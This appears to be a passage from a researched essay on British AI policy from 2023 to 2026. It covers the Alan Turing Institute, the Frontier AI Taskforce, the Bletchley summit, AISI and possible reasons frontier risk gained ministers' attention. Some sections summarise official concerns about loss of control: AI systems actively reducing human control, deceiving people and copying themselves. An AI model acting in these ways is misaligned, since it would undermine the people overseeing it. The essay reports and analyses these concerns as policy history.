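Britain already had a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, when ministers decided to build the Taskforce. Money partly explains why they set up a new body. The Turing's core grant was £15 million a year, less than a sixth of the Taskforce's initial budget, and much of it went on rent, administration and other running costs. For a couple of years the research council, EPSRC, had also provided this grant one year at a time. EPSRC's own panel thought this had done harm, because the institute could not build longer programmes without significant risk.

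The Turing had other income but needed government money to stay open, which made it awkward for the institute to disagree with the government. Its researchers still criticised ministers in 2022 and 2023. This dependence may have made the institute itself more cautious about what it published or campaigned for, though there is no direct evidence of this.

The institute was also slow. Its founding agreement let any board member veto a decision, and the founding universities still had great influence although they no longer contributed to its core costs. Some academics elsewhere complained that the Turing competed with them for grants when it should have been bringing them together. The panel found that several departments trusted the institute's advice, but others said it could not always work at the pace they needed. Nobody had settled whether advising government was one of its main jobs.

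The Alan Turing Institute also had no single message. In five years it had worked on several hundred projects, including forecasts of Arctic sea ice, an AI system for controlling airspace and tools to help track violent criminals. The panel warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation, and noted that no single function checked the quality of advice given in the institute's name. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was far smaller, but an official who met its staff would easily have understood what they wanted.

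The panel still praised the quality of the Turing's work and recommended another five years of funding if it reformed its governance, strategy and finances. By March 2024 Innes reported that the institute had substantially rewritten its constitution. By then the government had turned the Taskforce into AISI.

### Had it missed large language models?

In June 2023 Blair and Hague wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" and that government should wind down its functions and fund Sentinel instead. Adrian Smith dismissed their remarks as ill-informed. In a statement published in Times Higher Education, he said that the country needed a "trusted adviser" on AI and that the Turing was "uniquely placed" to be one, and he asked the government for significant investment in AI research.

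The more specific charge was that the institute had overlooked large language models. *A New National Purpose* complained that the institute's latest strategy, like those of Cambridge and the government, made "little to no mention" of them. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical essay, quotes this passage and also cites Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, who called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK".

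The institute was already paying attention to language models by the time Blair and Hague's report appeared. On 23 February 2023 it held a symposium on them that drew about 350 people. BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023) described the audience as apparently the whole of Britain's machine learning research community. Research Professional News' *Plan responds to “dramatic” rise in computer power with large language models* reported that the institute presented its new strategy, published that March, as a response to models such as ChatGPT.

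Both came after ChatGPT, though, so neither answers the complaint that the Turing had failed to see such models coming. Government and most universities had missed them too, and the institute could hardly have trained a leading model on £15 million a year, but it could have warned ministers at very little cost. Failing to do so was more damaging for a body that wanted to be the government's trusted adviser on AI, and it gave ministers a reason to turn to people from the companies and to smaller organisations that had been talking about advanced AI for years.

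### The turn towards defence

The Turing was already working on defence before 2025. Its March 2023 strategy made defence and national security one of three "grand challenges", alongside the environment and health, and the 2023 panel thought this a suitable plan for the next five years. In 2024 UKRI awarded the institute £100 million over five years.

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, wanted the institute to have a narrower remit and directed it to focus on defence. Another think tank, the Centre for British Progress, also criticised the institute in July 2025, saying the government should have it "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

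The institute was already cutting jobs and projects, and some staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, about a "toxic internal culture". An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025), sympathetic to Kyle, attributed the complaint to staff angry at losing their projects. It gave online safety and health inequality as examples of the work being cut, and said Kyle believed the institute should not be doing it. This was the kind of research that had made the Turing look like a counterweight to the focus on frontier risk.

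On 4 September Innes announced that she would step down, saying it was the "right time for new leadership". Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) linked her departure to the political pressure over defence. Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle the same month, but the policy remained in place. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reported employees saying that the institute needed a complete change of leadership.

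The Charity Commission closed its case on the Alan Turing Institute in March 2026 with formal advice and continued to monitor the institute's governance, and the chair, Doug Gurr, resigned on 1 April, according to the recruitment website AcademicJobs. UKRI published its midterm review at about the same time. Its reviewers wanted the Turing to adopt a single mission built around resilience, security and defence, bring back outside scientific scrutiny, and agree with its funder on how to measure value for money. The institute had until September to produce a plan, which independent assessors would then judge.

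UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (2026) pointed out that ministers had been urging the same mission for some time. The reviewers may simply have agreed with them. But the 2023 panel had endorsed a strategy with three missions, and the biggest change since then had been in the government's view of the institute's purpose.

The Turing did not become an advocate of the frontier-risk frame when it took on a defence mission. Testing the most capable models was AISI's job, and protecting Britain from hostile states is a different task from preventing an AI system from escaping human control. The Turing's new direction has at least as much in common with the aims of the Tony Blair Institute, which wanted the state to have its own technology. In October 2026, for example, the Turing advertised a permanent post, paying up to £115,000 a year, for a "Distinguished Scientist,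 Sovereign Language Modelling".

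## How frontier risk reached the prime minister, March to November 2023

On 22 March 2023, a week before ministers published their white paper, the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused.

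British ministers did not take up the idea, and in the white paper they called specific action on foundation models premature. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* discussed their next announcement alongside the debate over a pause, but the ministers did not mention the letter.

By November the same government had persuaded 27 other countries and the European Union to sign a declaration that AI might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It reached that position through a series of announcements, each describing the problem a little differently from the last.

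### £100 million for British AI

On 24 April Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had first promised in March in an update to its security and foreign policy review. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the taskforce mainly as an economic project. The money would pay for foundation model infrastructure and for AI in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. They modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Covid-19 vaccines.

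From the start, ministers presented safety as a way to encourage adoption. Donelan said safety and reliability were the greatest capability Britain could develop, because people and businesses would then trust the technology enough to use it. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned catastrophe. The announcement was closest to the state-capacity frame, and Doug Gurr, the Alan Turing Institute's chair, congratulated the government on an "exciting investment".

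The Taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It had no chair yet, so Matt Clifford advised them both. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new companies, and chaired the research funder ARIA. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. According to Time, he helped design the Taskforce that spring because he thought he could bridge the gap between those companies and government. He told the magazine that governments had protocols for talking to one another but none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

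### Three chief executives in Downing Street

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chloe Smith, technology secretary during Donelan's maternity leave, also attended. In a joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In the March white paper, ministers had mentioned existential risk only as one entry in a planned register. Two months later the prime minister raised its status considerably by discussing it with the heads of companies building AI models.

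The Taskforce would still help to improve public services, but Sunak and the executives gave it a second purpose, to develop approaches to safety that might inform those of other countries.

*Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based on two sources who knew about it. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to agree that the government could test their latest models before release.

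The dates do not quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have known about it in advance, since the executives must have signed before publication, or Perrigo's sources may have merged two conversations. Later announcements support the rest of the account. Ministers announced the summit two weeks after the meeting and within a month confirmed the companies' promise of access.

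The declaration was a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives and hundreds of researchers signed it. Unlike the signatories of the pause letter, they did not ask anyone to stop training models, so a government could endorse the sentence without committing to a particular policy.

### The summit and the new chair

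On 7 June, during a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the previous week's warning that AI might "endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". City AM's *Sunak in DC* mentioned nuclear war in its headline.

Ministers still described the summit's subject broadly, as "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". They also used the announcement to promote British industry, noting that the AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people, and that Palantir, an American data company, would base its European AI development in Britain.

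On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the Taskforce's chair. Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on progress in AI since 2018. In April, shortly before ministers announced the Taskforce's funding, he had published the essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the Financial Times. He warned that a few companies were racing to build systems more capable than people without knowing how to make them safe, and he wanted governments to step in.

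In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers presented Hogarth as an investor and an authority on AI, and did not mention the essay. But they changed the Taskforce's immediate work by making safety research before the summit "a key focus". The Taskforce would also help develop international safeguards, and the companies had now promised it "early or priority access" to their models. Hogarth said the field of AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". To avoid conflicts of interest, he agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

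The four research organisations published their main 2023 reports after Sunak announced the summit. The Tony Blair Institute published its report in mid-June, the Ada Lovelace Institute followed on 18 July, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Turing's security centre published a joint guide in August.

### From foundation models to frontier AI

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name in its first progress report on 7 September. Hogarth reasoned that models better at writing software could increase the threat of cyber attacks, and that models better at biology could increase the threat from pathogens. Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the unit's role in evaluating systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security" (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

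The new name covered only the most capable foundation models, whereas the old one had covered them all. By September, ministers and Hogarth were describing a rather different job for the unit from the one Sunak and Donelan had funded in April.

| Date in 2023 | Stated purpose of the Taskforce |
|---|---|
| 24 April | To ensure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models" |
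| 24 May | To improve public services, and to advance approaches to safety |
| 18 June | To carry out safety research before the summit, while still "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of AI |
| 7 September | To assemble researchers in government who could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" |

In the September statement to Parliament, ministers still expected the Taskforce to serve its original purpose of strengthening British AI and finding uses for it in the public sector. They also postponed their response to the white paper consultation, which had drawn more than 400 replies, so that they could take account of the summit.

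Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Rajkumar had three years of such experience. Eleven weeks later, the team's members had more than 50 years between them, though years of experience are a crude measure of a state's ability to test AI. The recruits included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profits concerned with catastrophic risk. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director.

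The Taskforce's advisory board had seven initial members. Three were senior national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. The two AI scientists were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, who researched ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, was there to speak about the use of AI in society. Clifford was vice-chair. He and Jonathan Black, an official, represented the prime minister in preparations for the summit. No member came from a trade union or a rights organisation.

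The Taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction declaration, and ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. But it also brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop tests of the social effects of frontier models.

### A small meeting with a narrow agenda

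On 4 September ministers had published five objectives for the summit. The first four concerned frontier AI: understanding its risks, cooperating internationally, deciding what companies should do, and finding areas for joint research. The fifth was to show how safe AI could do good. In June they had included frontier systems among the AI risks the summit would discuss, but by September those systems were nearly the whole agenda.

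In the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers said they wanted to concentrate on misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control. They said that much more powerful models might soon appear, and that even the developers found it hard to predict what these models could do. They thought this required an urgent international conversation that nobody was yet having.

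The organisers said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or the automation of jobs, but did not want to duplicate work already under way at the Council of Europe, the G7, the OECD and other bodies. The Council of Europe, for example, was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The argument was weaker within Britain, where the organisers relied on the white paper to deal with such harms, because the white paper gave victims no new right to redress.

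In early October, Clifford used X to defend the size of the summit. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported him saying that Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, was a small venue and that he wanted a tightly focused discussion. The guests would be roughly equal numbers of ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and people from civil society. He also answered the complaint that large companies would write rules to keep out smaller rivals, saying he wanted the opposite. Tech Monitor quoted him saying that firms with dangerous systems "should be subject to greater scrutiny" and that others "should be free to innovate".

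Start-ups and their investors still objected. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist, told The Next Web (2023) that their exclusion was "disappointing". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute worried that ministers had narrowed the summit's remit.

The final guest list, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit* (2023), was longer and more varied than Clifford had suggested. It listed 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 companies and industry groups, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. Sony and Salesforce were on it, although neither was building the most powerful models. Half of the industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

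The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute all received places, but the Tony Blair Institute did not. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety were there, and so were two American critics of the organisers' agenda, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which campaign against present harms. The organisers invited no trade unions.

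### What officials wrote about the risks

On 25 October the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit. It defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models".

This definition has no fixed threshold. In October 2023 it mainly covered the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. A model would no longer count once newer ones had clearly overtaken it, even if thousands of offices still used it. The benefits office's chatbot would therefore be frontier AI only while its supplier kept up with the best models. The definition also leaves out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because it can do only a narrow range of tasks. Officials recognised the difficulty and warned that a frontier model might make such specialised tools easier for a malicious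 person to use.

By a rough count, they gave societal harms about 1,200 words, a little under a third of the discussion of particular risks, compared with 1,500 for misuse and 1,100 for loss of control.

Under societal harms, officials discussed false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. They warned that bias in recruitment, lending or healthcare could have "profound consequences", and that people might be unable to find out whether their race or gender had affected how a system treated them. Lawyers for the Ada Lovelace Institute had found much the same problem of proof that summer. But officials mostly looked for technical solutions, such as better training data. They described discrimination as partly "a kind of alignment problem", meaning that a system behaved in ways its developers had not intended. They did not discuss how a victim might complain or win compensation.

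Officials discussed misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and deliberate disinformation. They made fairly cautious claims about existing models. A model could explain laboratory work, but studies had not yet shown whether it helped an attacker more than an ordinary web search would. Models saved skilled hackers time but often gave wrong or useless answers. Officials expected both kinds of help to improve.

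Officials described two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In one, organisations gradually hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, and later find that they cannot take them back. Officials cited medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed American patients as an early sign of the trouble this could cause. This would also worry people who framed AI as a social harm, since the organisation handing over decisions could be a hospital or a benefits office.

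In the other, an AI system actively works to reduce human control. The system would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed when people tried to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from unintended goals acquired in training. Officials saw early signs of the ability in models that could deceive people in simple games, but no existing system could copy itself and keep itself running on the internet. They called a catastrophe of this kind "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

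Officials said the paper was not a statement of government policy. Its reviewers, who held quite different views, included Bengio and Christiano from the Taskforce's board, Alexander Babuta of the Turing, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Officials wrote that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust that would deny people the benefits of the technology. Donelan had said something similar in April.

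### The open letter and the alternative events

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the campaign group Connected by Data and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group coordinated it. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and union confederations from Europe and the United States, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

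Their main complaints were that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that it concentrated on remote risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They gave examples of harms already happening, such as algorithms dismissing people from their jobs and lenders profiling people by postcode. They did not reject concern about the future, and argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

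The guest list supports the first complaint as far as unions are concerned, but it is less clear that the organisers had shut out civil society as a whole. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both signed the letter, were on the guest list. The letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" is more accurate than its phrase "closed door event". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that "tech bros and politicians" should not decide the future of AI alone.

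On 31 October the three coordinating organisations spoke at an alternative event, the AI and Society Forum, at the Wellcome Collection in London. The government had already held official events with the Turing, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society. In its summary, it reported that participants broadly agreed with the risks on the agenda but raised further risks to society. Margetts, an Oxford professor who attended the summit, joked that there had been an official fringe, a "fringe of the fringe" and a "post-fringe". People at those events could discuss a wider range of harms, but they were not present when governments and companies reached their agreements.

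### The speech, the declaration and the institute

Sunak had set out his own position at the Royal Society on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the extinction declaration in full, five months after its publication. He placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said people need not lose sleep over it. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning of such risks.

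Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and announced that Britain would set up the AI Safety Institute to test new models. He did not propose a law, because he did not see how Parliament could write sensible rules for something it did not fully understand. He also listed ways in which AI was already improving public services, including "clamping down on benefit fraudsters". Many of the letter's signatories thought systems of that kind most needed control.

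On 1 November the countries at the summit, including China and the United States, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The next day the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it described in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

| | Sunak's speech | Bletchley Declaration | AISI's founding document |
|---|---|---|---|
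| Present harms | Bias and misinformation are among the risks AISI will explore | Fairness, privacy and human rights are "critically important" | Societal impacts are one of four priorities for testing |
| Misuse | Weapons, terrorism, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | A priority for testing |
| Loss of control | Unlikely, but could lead to extinction | "Issues of control"; catastrophic harm is possible | A priority for testing, including deception and self-copying |
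| Regulation | No "rush to regulate" | Each country may choose its own approach | AISI is "not a regulator" |

Of the three texts, the Declaration contains the most about present harms. It notes that AI is already used in housing, employment, education and justice, and affirms the "necessity and urgency" of protecting rights and reducing bias. But its agenda for future work covers only frontier AI. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to deal with them. The Declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", although Sunak had quoted a statement containing "extinction" six days earlier.

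About 150 people attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Many wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Some also suggested stronger measures on frontier risks, such as turning companies' voluntary promises into law or presuming a model was dangerous until its developer had shown it was safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits in South Korea and France.

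On 2 November a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing. The companies would support independent evaluation of their next models, and governments would build the expertise to carry it out. Ministers later told Parliament that this was an agreement to test models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, and Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that the government had given few details about how early access would work. Countries also backed a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, with Bengio leading the writing and AISI providing staff.

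Ministers gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It would test models, carry out safety research and share information. Its tests of societal impact would cover bias, harm to privacy and damage to trust in institutions, building on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing, among others. Ministers also suggested that AISI might help set up a way for the public to report harms. But AISI would not certify any system as safe, and companies would still decide when to release their models.

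## Why frontier risk won ministers' attention

Ministers funded the Taskforce on 24 April 2023 without mentioning catastrophe, and Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. Whatever drew his attention to frontier risk had probably done so by then.

These dates rule out some popular explanations for the summit. Blair and Hague published their report in mid-June, the government appointed Ian Hogarth on 18 June, the Ada Lovelace Institute published its report in July, and the government named the Taskforce's advisory board in September. All of these came too late to have caused the summit, but they could still have influenced what ministers did next.

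There are six main explanations. Several could be true at once, since one might explain the timing and another why ministers chose a summit and a laboratory over a law.

### Which organisations ministers met

Ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations every quarter. Sunak's lists for 2023, beginning with *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023*, include none of the four research organisations. He recorded meetings about AI with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the investment firm Greylock Partners, the Hoover Institution (an American think tank) and Elon Musk's companies. He also discussed the summit with the Archbishop of Canterbury the day after it ended.

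DSIT ministers met all four organisations, but not often. The table shows how many entries name each one in the department's quarterly lists for April to December.

| | April–June | July–September | October–December | Total | Before 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tony Blair Institute | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
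| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Four of the Turing's nine entries were not specifically about AI, including the two before the summit announcement. Its chair, Doug Gurr, discussed AI with Michelle Donelan on 20 April, but the entry gives only his name. Nearly all of these meetings were roundtables. On 29 August, for example, Donelan met eight organisations together, including the Turing, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Anthropic had a meeting to itself the same day.

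Over the same nine months, DSIT's ministers recorded seven one-to-one meetings with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Of the four research organisations, only the Turing had anything similar, a visit from Donelan in October.

The lists omit emails, briefing papers and meetings with civil servants. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience mostly advised civil servants, so its low count is a poor measure of its influence. Political advisers' contacts with companies may appear only as hospitality. *Number 10 special advisers hospitality, April to June 2023* records that Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, had dinner with the AI company Faculty on 23 May, the night before the three chief executives came to Downing Street. It does not record what they discussed.

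Some of the records are also missing. The government created DSIT in February 2023, but the department's published series starts with April to June, so it does not cover the weeks in which ministers were finishing the white paper. DCMS (2023), the culture department that had previously handled digital policy, published a list for January to March, but the table does not include it. The published lists are also careless. In one entry, an official has left the note "come back to for list" where the names should be, and an entry for a September meeting about AI gives no names.

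### Think tank groundwork

If think tanks won Sunak over, they must have had suitable proposals ready by May 2023 and some way of getting them to him.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the think tank most likely to have won ministers' attention for frontier risk. It had been pressing its case since 2021 and knew many officials. But its proposals had not included a laboratory to test companies' models or a world summit, and they had attracted little money in almost two years.

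The Tony Blair Institute's first *New National Purpose* report came out in February 2023, early enough to have influenced the April decision to fund the Taskforce. But it was about strengthening the state, so it does not explain why Sunak turned his attention to catastrophic risk in May. Hague attended a roundtable on AI with Jonathan Berry, the AI minister, on 7 June, the day Sunak announced the summit. Blair and Hague may have shared their second report privately before publishing it, but there is no public record that they did.

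The groundwork probably mattered more once ministers had decided to act, because the government had few experts of its own. In *The silent coup*, an article based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, Dunn (2026) describes how little technical knowledge Whitehall had. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who joined Downing Street in 2020, told him that familiarity with science and technology was "very often completely absent". Another source complained that senior officials at DSIT had "outsourced technical understanding to universities and institutions".

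A government in that position needs help from whichever outside experts are available. Non-profits concerned with catastrophic risk had spent years training people to test models for dangerous abilities, and the Taskforce hired some of them that summer. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing had trained people too, but many of them were experts in law, ethics and public services. The non-profits' groundwork helps to explain what kind of unit the Taskforce became, but it does little to explain why the prime minister wanted one.

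### Networks and money

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy and disinformation, investigated people involved in the Taskforce. It concluded in October 2023 that existential risk was on the summit's agenda because of "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy".

| Person | Role | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was advising Open Philanthropy, and living with its executive director, when it gave OpenAI $30 million |
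| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board | Two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Mila, the research institute he founded, had received $10 million from Google since 2016 |
| David Krueger | Researcher at the Taskforce | Had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism |

Neither The Citizens nor Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a version of the same investigation, printed a reply from any of the four. DSIT did not respond to a request for comment or say whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The Taskforce had said in its September progress report that all appointments would comply with the department's conflict-of-interest policy, but DSIT did not explain what this meant in practice. Clifford had rejected the more general charge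 that the summit would help large companies shut out smaller rivals.

Readers can check many of the details. Open Philanthropy, for instance, disclosed its ties to Christiano on its website. The questions about conflicts of interest were reasonable, and the department should have answered them. But The Citizens did not distinguish between research funding and personal income, an important distinction in Krueger's case.

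More seriously, most of the people it named arrived too late. Christiano and Bengio joined the board after Sunak had announced the summit, and there is no evidence that Krueger was advising him in May. Clifford was advising him then, but The Citizens linked Clifford to DeepMind's founders, not to effective altruism. It also treated technology companies and effective altruists as a single influence, although they often want different things. An investor in an AI company usually wants people to buy its products soon, whereas some effective altruists want the technology to develop more slowly.

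spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made a similar argument from a very different political position. It claimed that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", and that billionaires such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had bought respectability for fringe ideas. This is weak corroboration, because spiked, like The Citizens, inferred influence largely from who had paid whom.

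A more modest account of donor influence fits the dates better. Effective altruist donors had funded research on catastrophic risk for years, including at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. By the time ministers wanted advice, many of the people who could advise them had received this money. That would have given the donors some influence over the field without having to capture anyone in government.

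### Company access and interest

The companies had much better access to Sunak than the research organisations did, and at the right time. The table sets some of the recorded meetings, including one from the Cabinet Office (2023) list, beside the government's announcements.

| Date in 2023 | Recorded meeting | Government announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Sunak and OpenAI, on AI in public services, with a demonstration of a model | |
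| 29 March | | White paper |
| 24 April | Sunak and DeepMind, on the "opportunities and risks" of frontier AI | £100 million for the Taskforce |
| 26–27 April | Donelan with DeepMind, then Anthropic | |
| 10 May | Chloe Smith and Jonathan Berry with Geoffrey Hinton | |
| 18 May | Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, with Hinton | |
| 22 May | Smith and Entrepreneur First, on AI | |
| 24 May | Sunak with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Statement mentioning "existential threats" |
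| 7 June | | Summit |

Dunn's article describes some of the background. Henry de Zoete, who had once worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, arrived in Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same warning. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake recording of the prime minister's voice. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI was an existential threat.

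The sequence is plausible, but some of the details are doubtful. Dunn places Hinton's meeting with Burghart shortly after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, while the official list dates it to May 2023. One of his sources said the government's Office for AI published "nothing" in 2023, although the office's name was on the white paper. Sunak's own list gives the subject of the 13 February meeting as what AI could do for public services. If Altman also warned him about the dangers that day, the warning had little visible effect on the white paper six weeks later.

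It is less clear whether the companies came up with the idea of a summit. In Perrigo's account, Sunak invited the three executives to one, and the idea of a British summit on AI went back to the Lords committee of 2018. It is also unclear who brought up existential risk on 24 May. A commenter on the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* pointed out that the joint statement does not quote Sunak using the phrase.

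Critics argue that the companies also had selfish reasons to talk about catastrophe, because such talk makes their products sound powerful, draws attention away from harms they are already causing, and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* gives some grounds for suspicion. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within 15 months OpenAI was lobbying against what the institute called a minor safety provision.

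If the companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors, however, they did not get them from Britain, which asked the largest developers to submit to testing and left smaller ones alone. Not every company welcomed talk of danger, either. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had protested, "You're putting people off AI". Meta may have been defending its commercial interests, but companies in the industry clearly disagreed about what those interests were.

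Hassabis's access to a second government offers another test of how much access mattered. In November 2024 he spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet and, according to Dunn, presented AI as a solution for government. Case remembered "real enthusiasm" among the ministers. In both governments, ministers moved towards what Hassabis was telling them. But Starmer's ministers were short of money and already wanted to hear that AI could help, so he may only have encouraged them.

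### Later jobs at Anthropic

Both Sunak and Clifford have since gone to work for Anthropic, which makes the question of motive hard to avoid.

Sunak took a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' jobs, concluded in its *Business appointment application* (2025) that nobody could reasonably see the post as a reward for something he had done in office. It noted that he had met Anthropic only once in Downing Street, as part of a group, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision of his that was specific to the company. Sunak said that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. He could not lobby the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after leaving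 office.

ACOBA relied heavily on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it. The list of Sunak's meetings supports their account on one point, since the only entry that names Anthropic is the meeting of 24 May 2023. But a politician can help a whole industry without favouring one company, and the committee accepted that some of Sunak's policies might have benefited Anthropic.

Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs in 2026. He said the company took seriously the belief that people "want real agency" over how AI is used. He first planned to keep chairing ARIA, the public research funder, but after widespread criticism he said he would step down and stay for six months as interim chair. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, by the head of a campaign group, complained that British start-ups would now be competing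 against the man meant to champion them.

These jobs are evidence that senior people in British AI policy and the leading companies were close and valued one another, but they do not prove why Sunak or Clifford acted as they did in 2023. Either man could have been seeking a future job, though a company would also want to hire people who had sincerely shared its concerns. Commentators were speculating that Sunak would move to Silicon Valley for work even before he left office. Nobody has produced evidence that he had discussed a job with Anthropic when he called the summit.

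### A policy window

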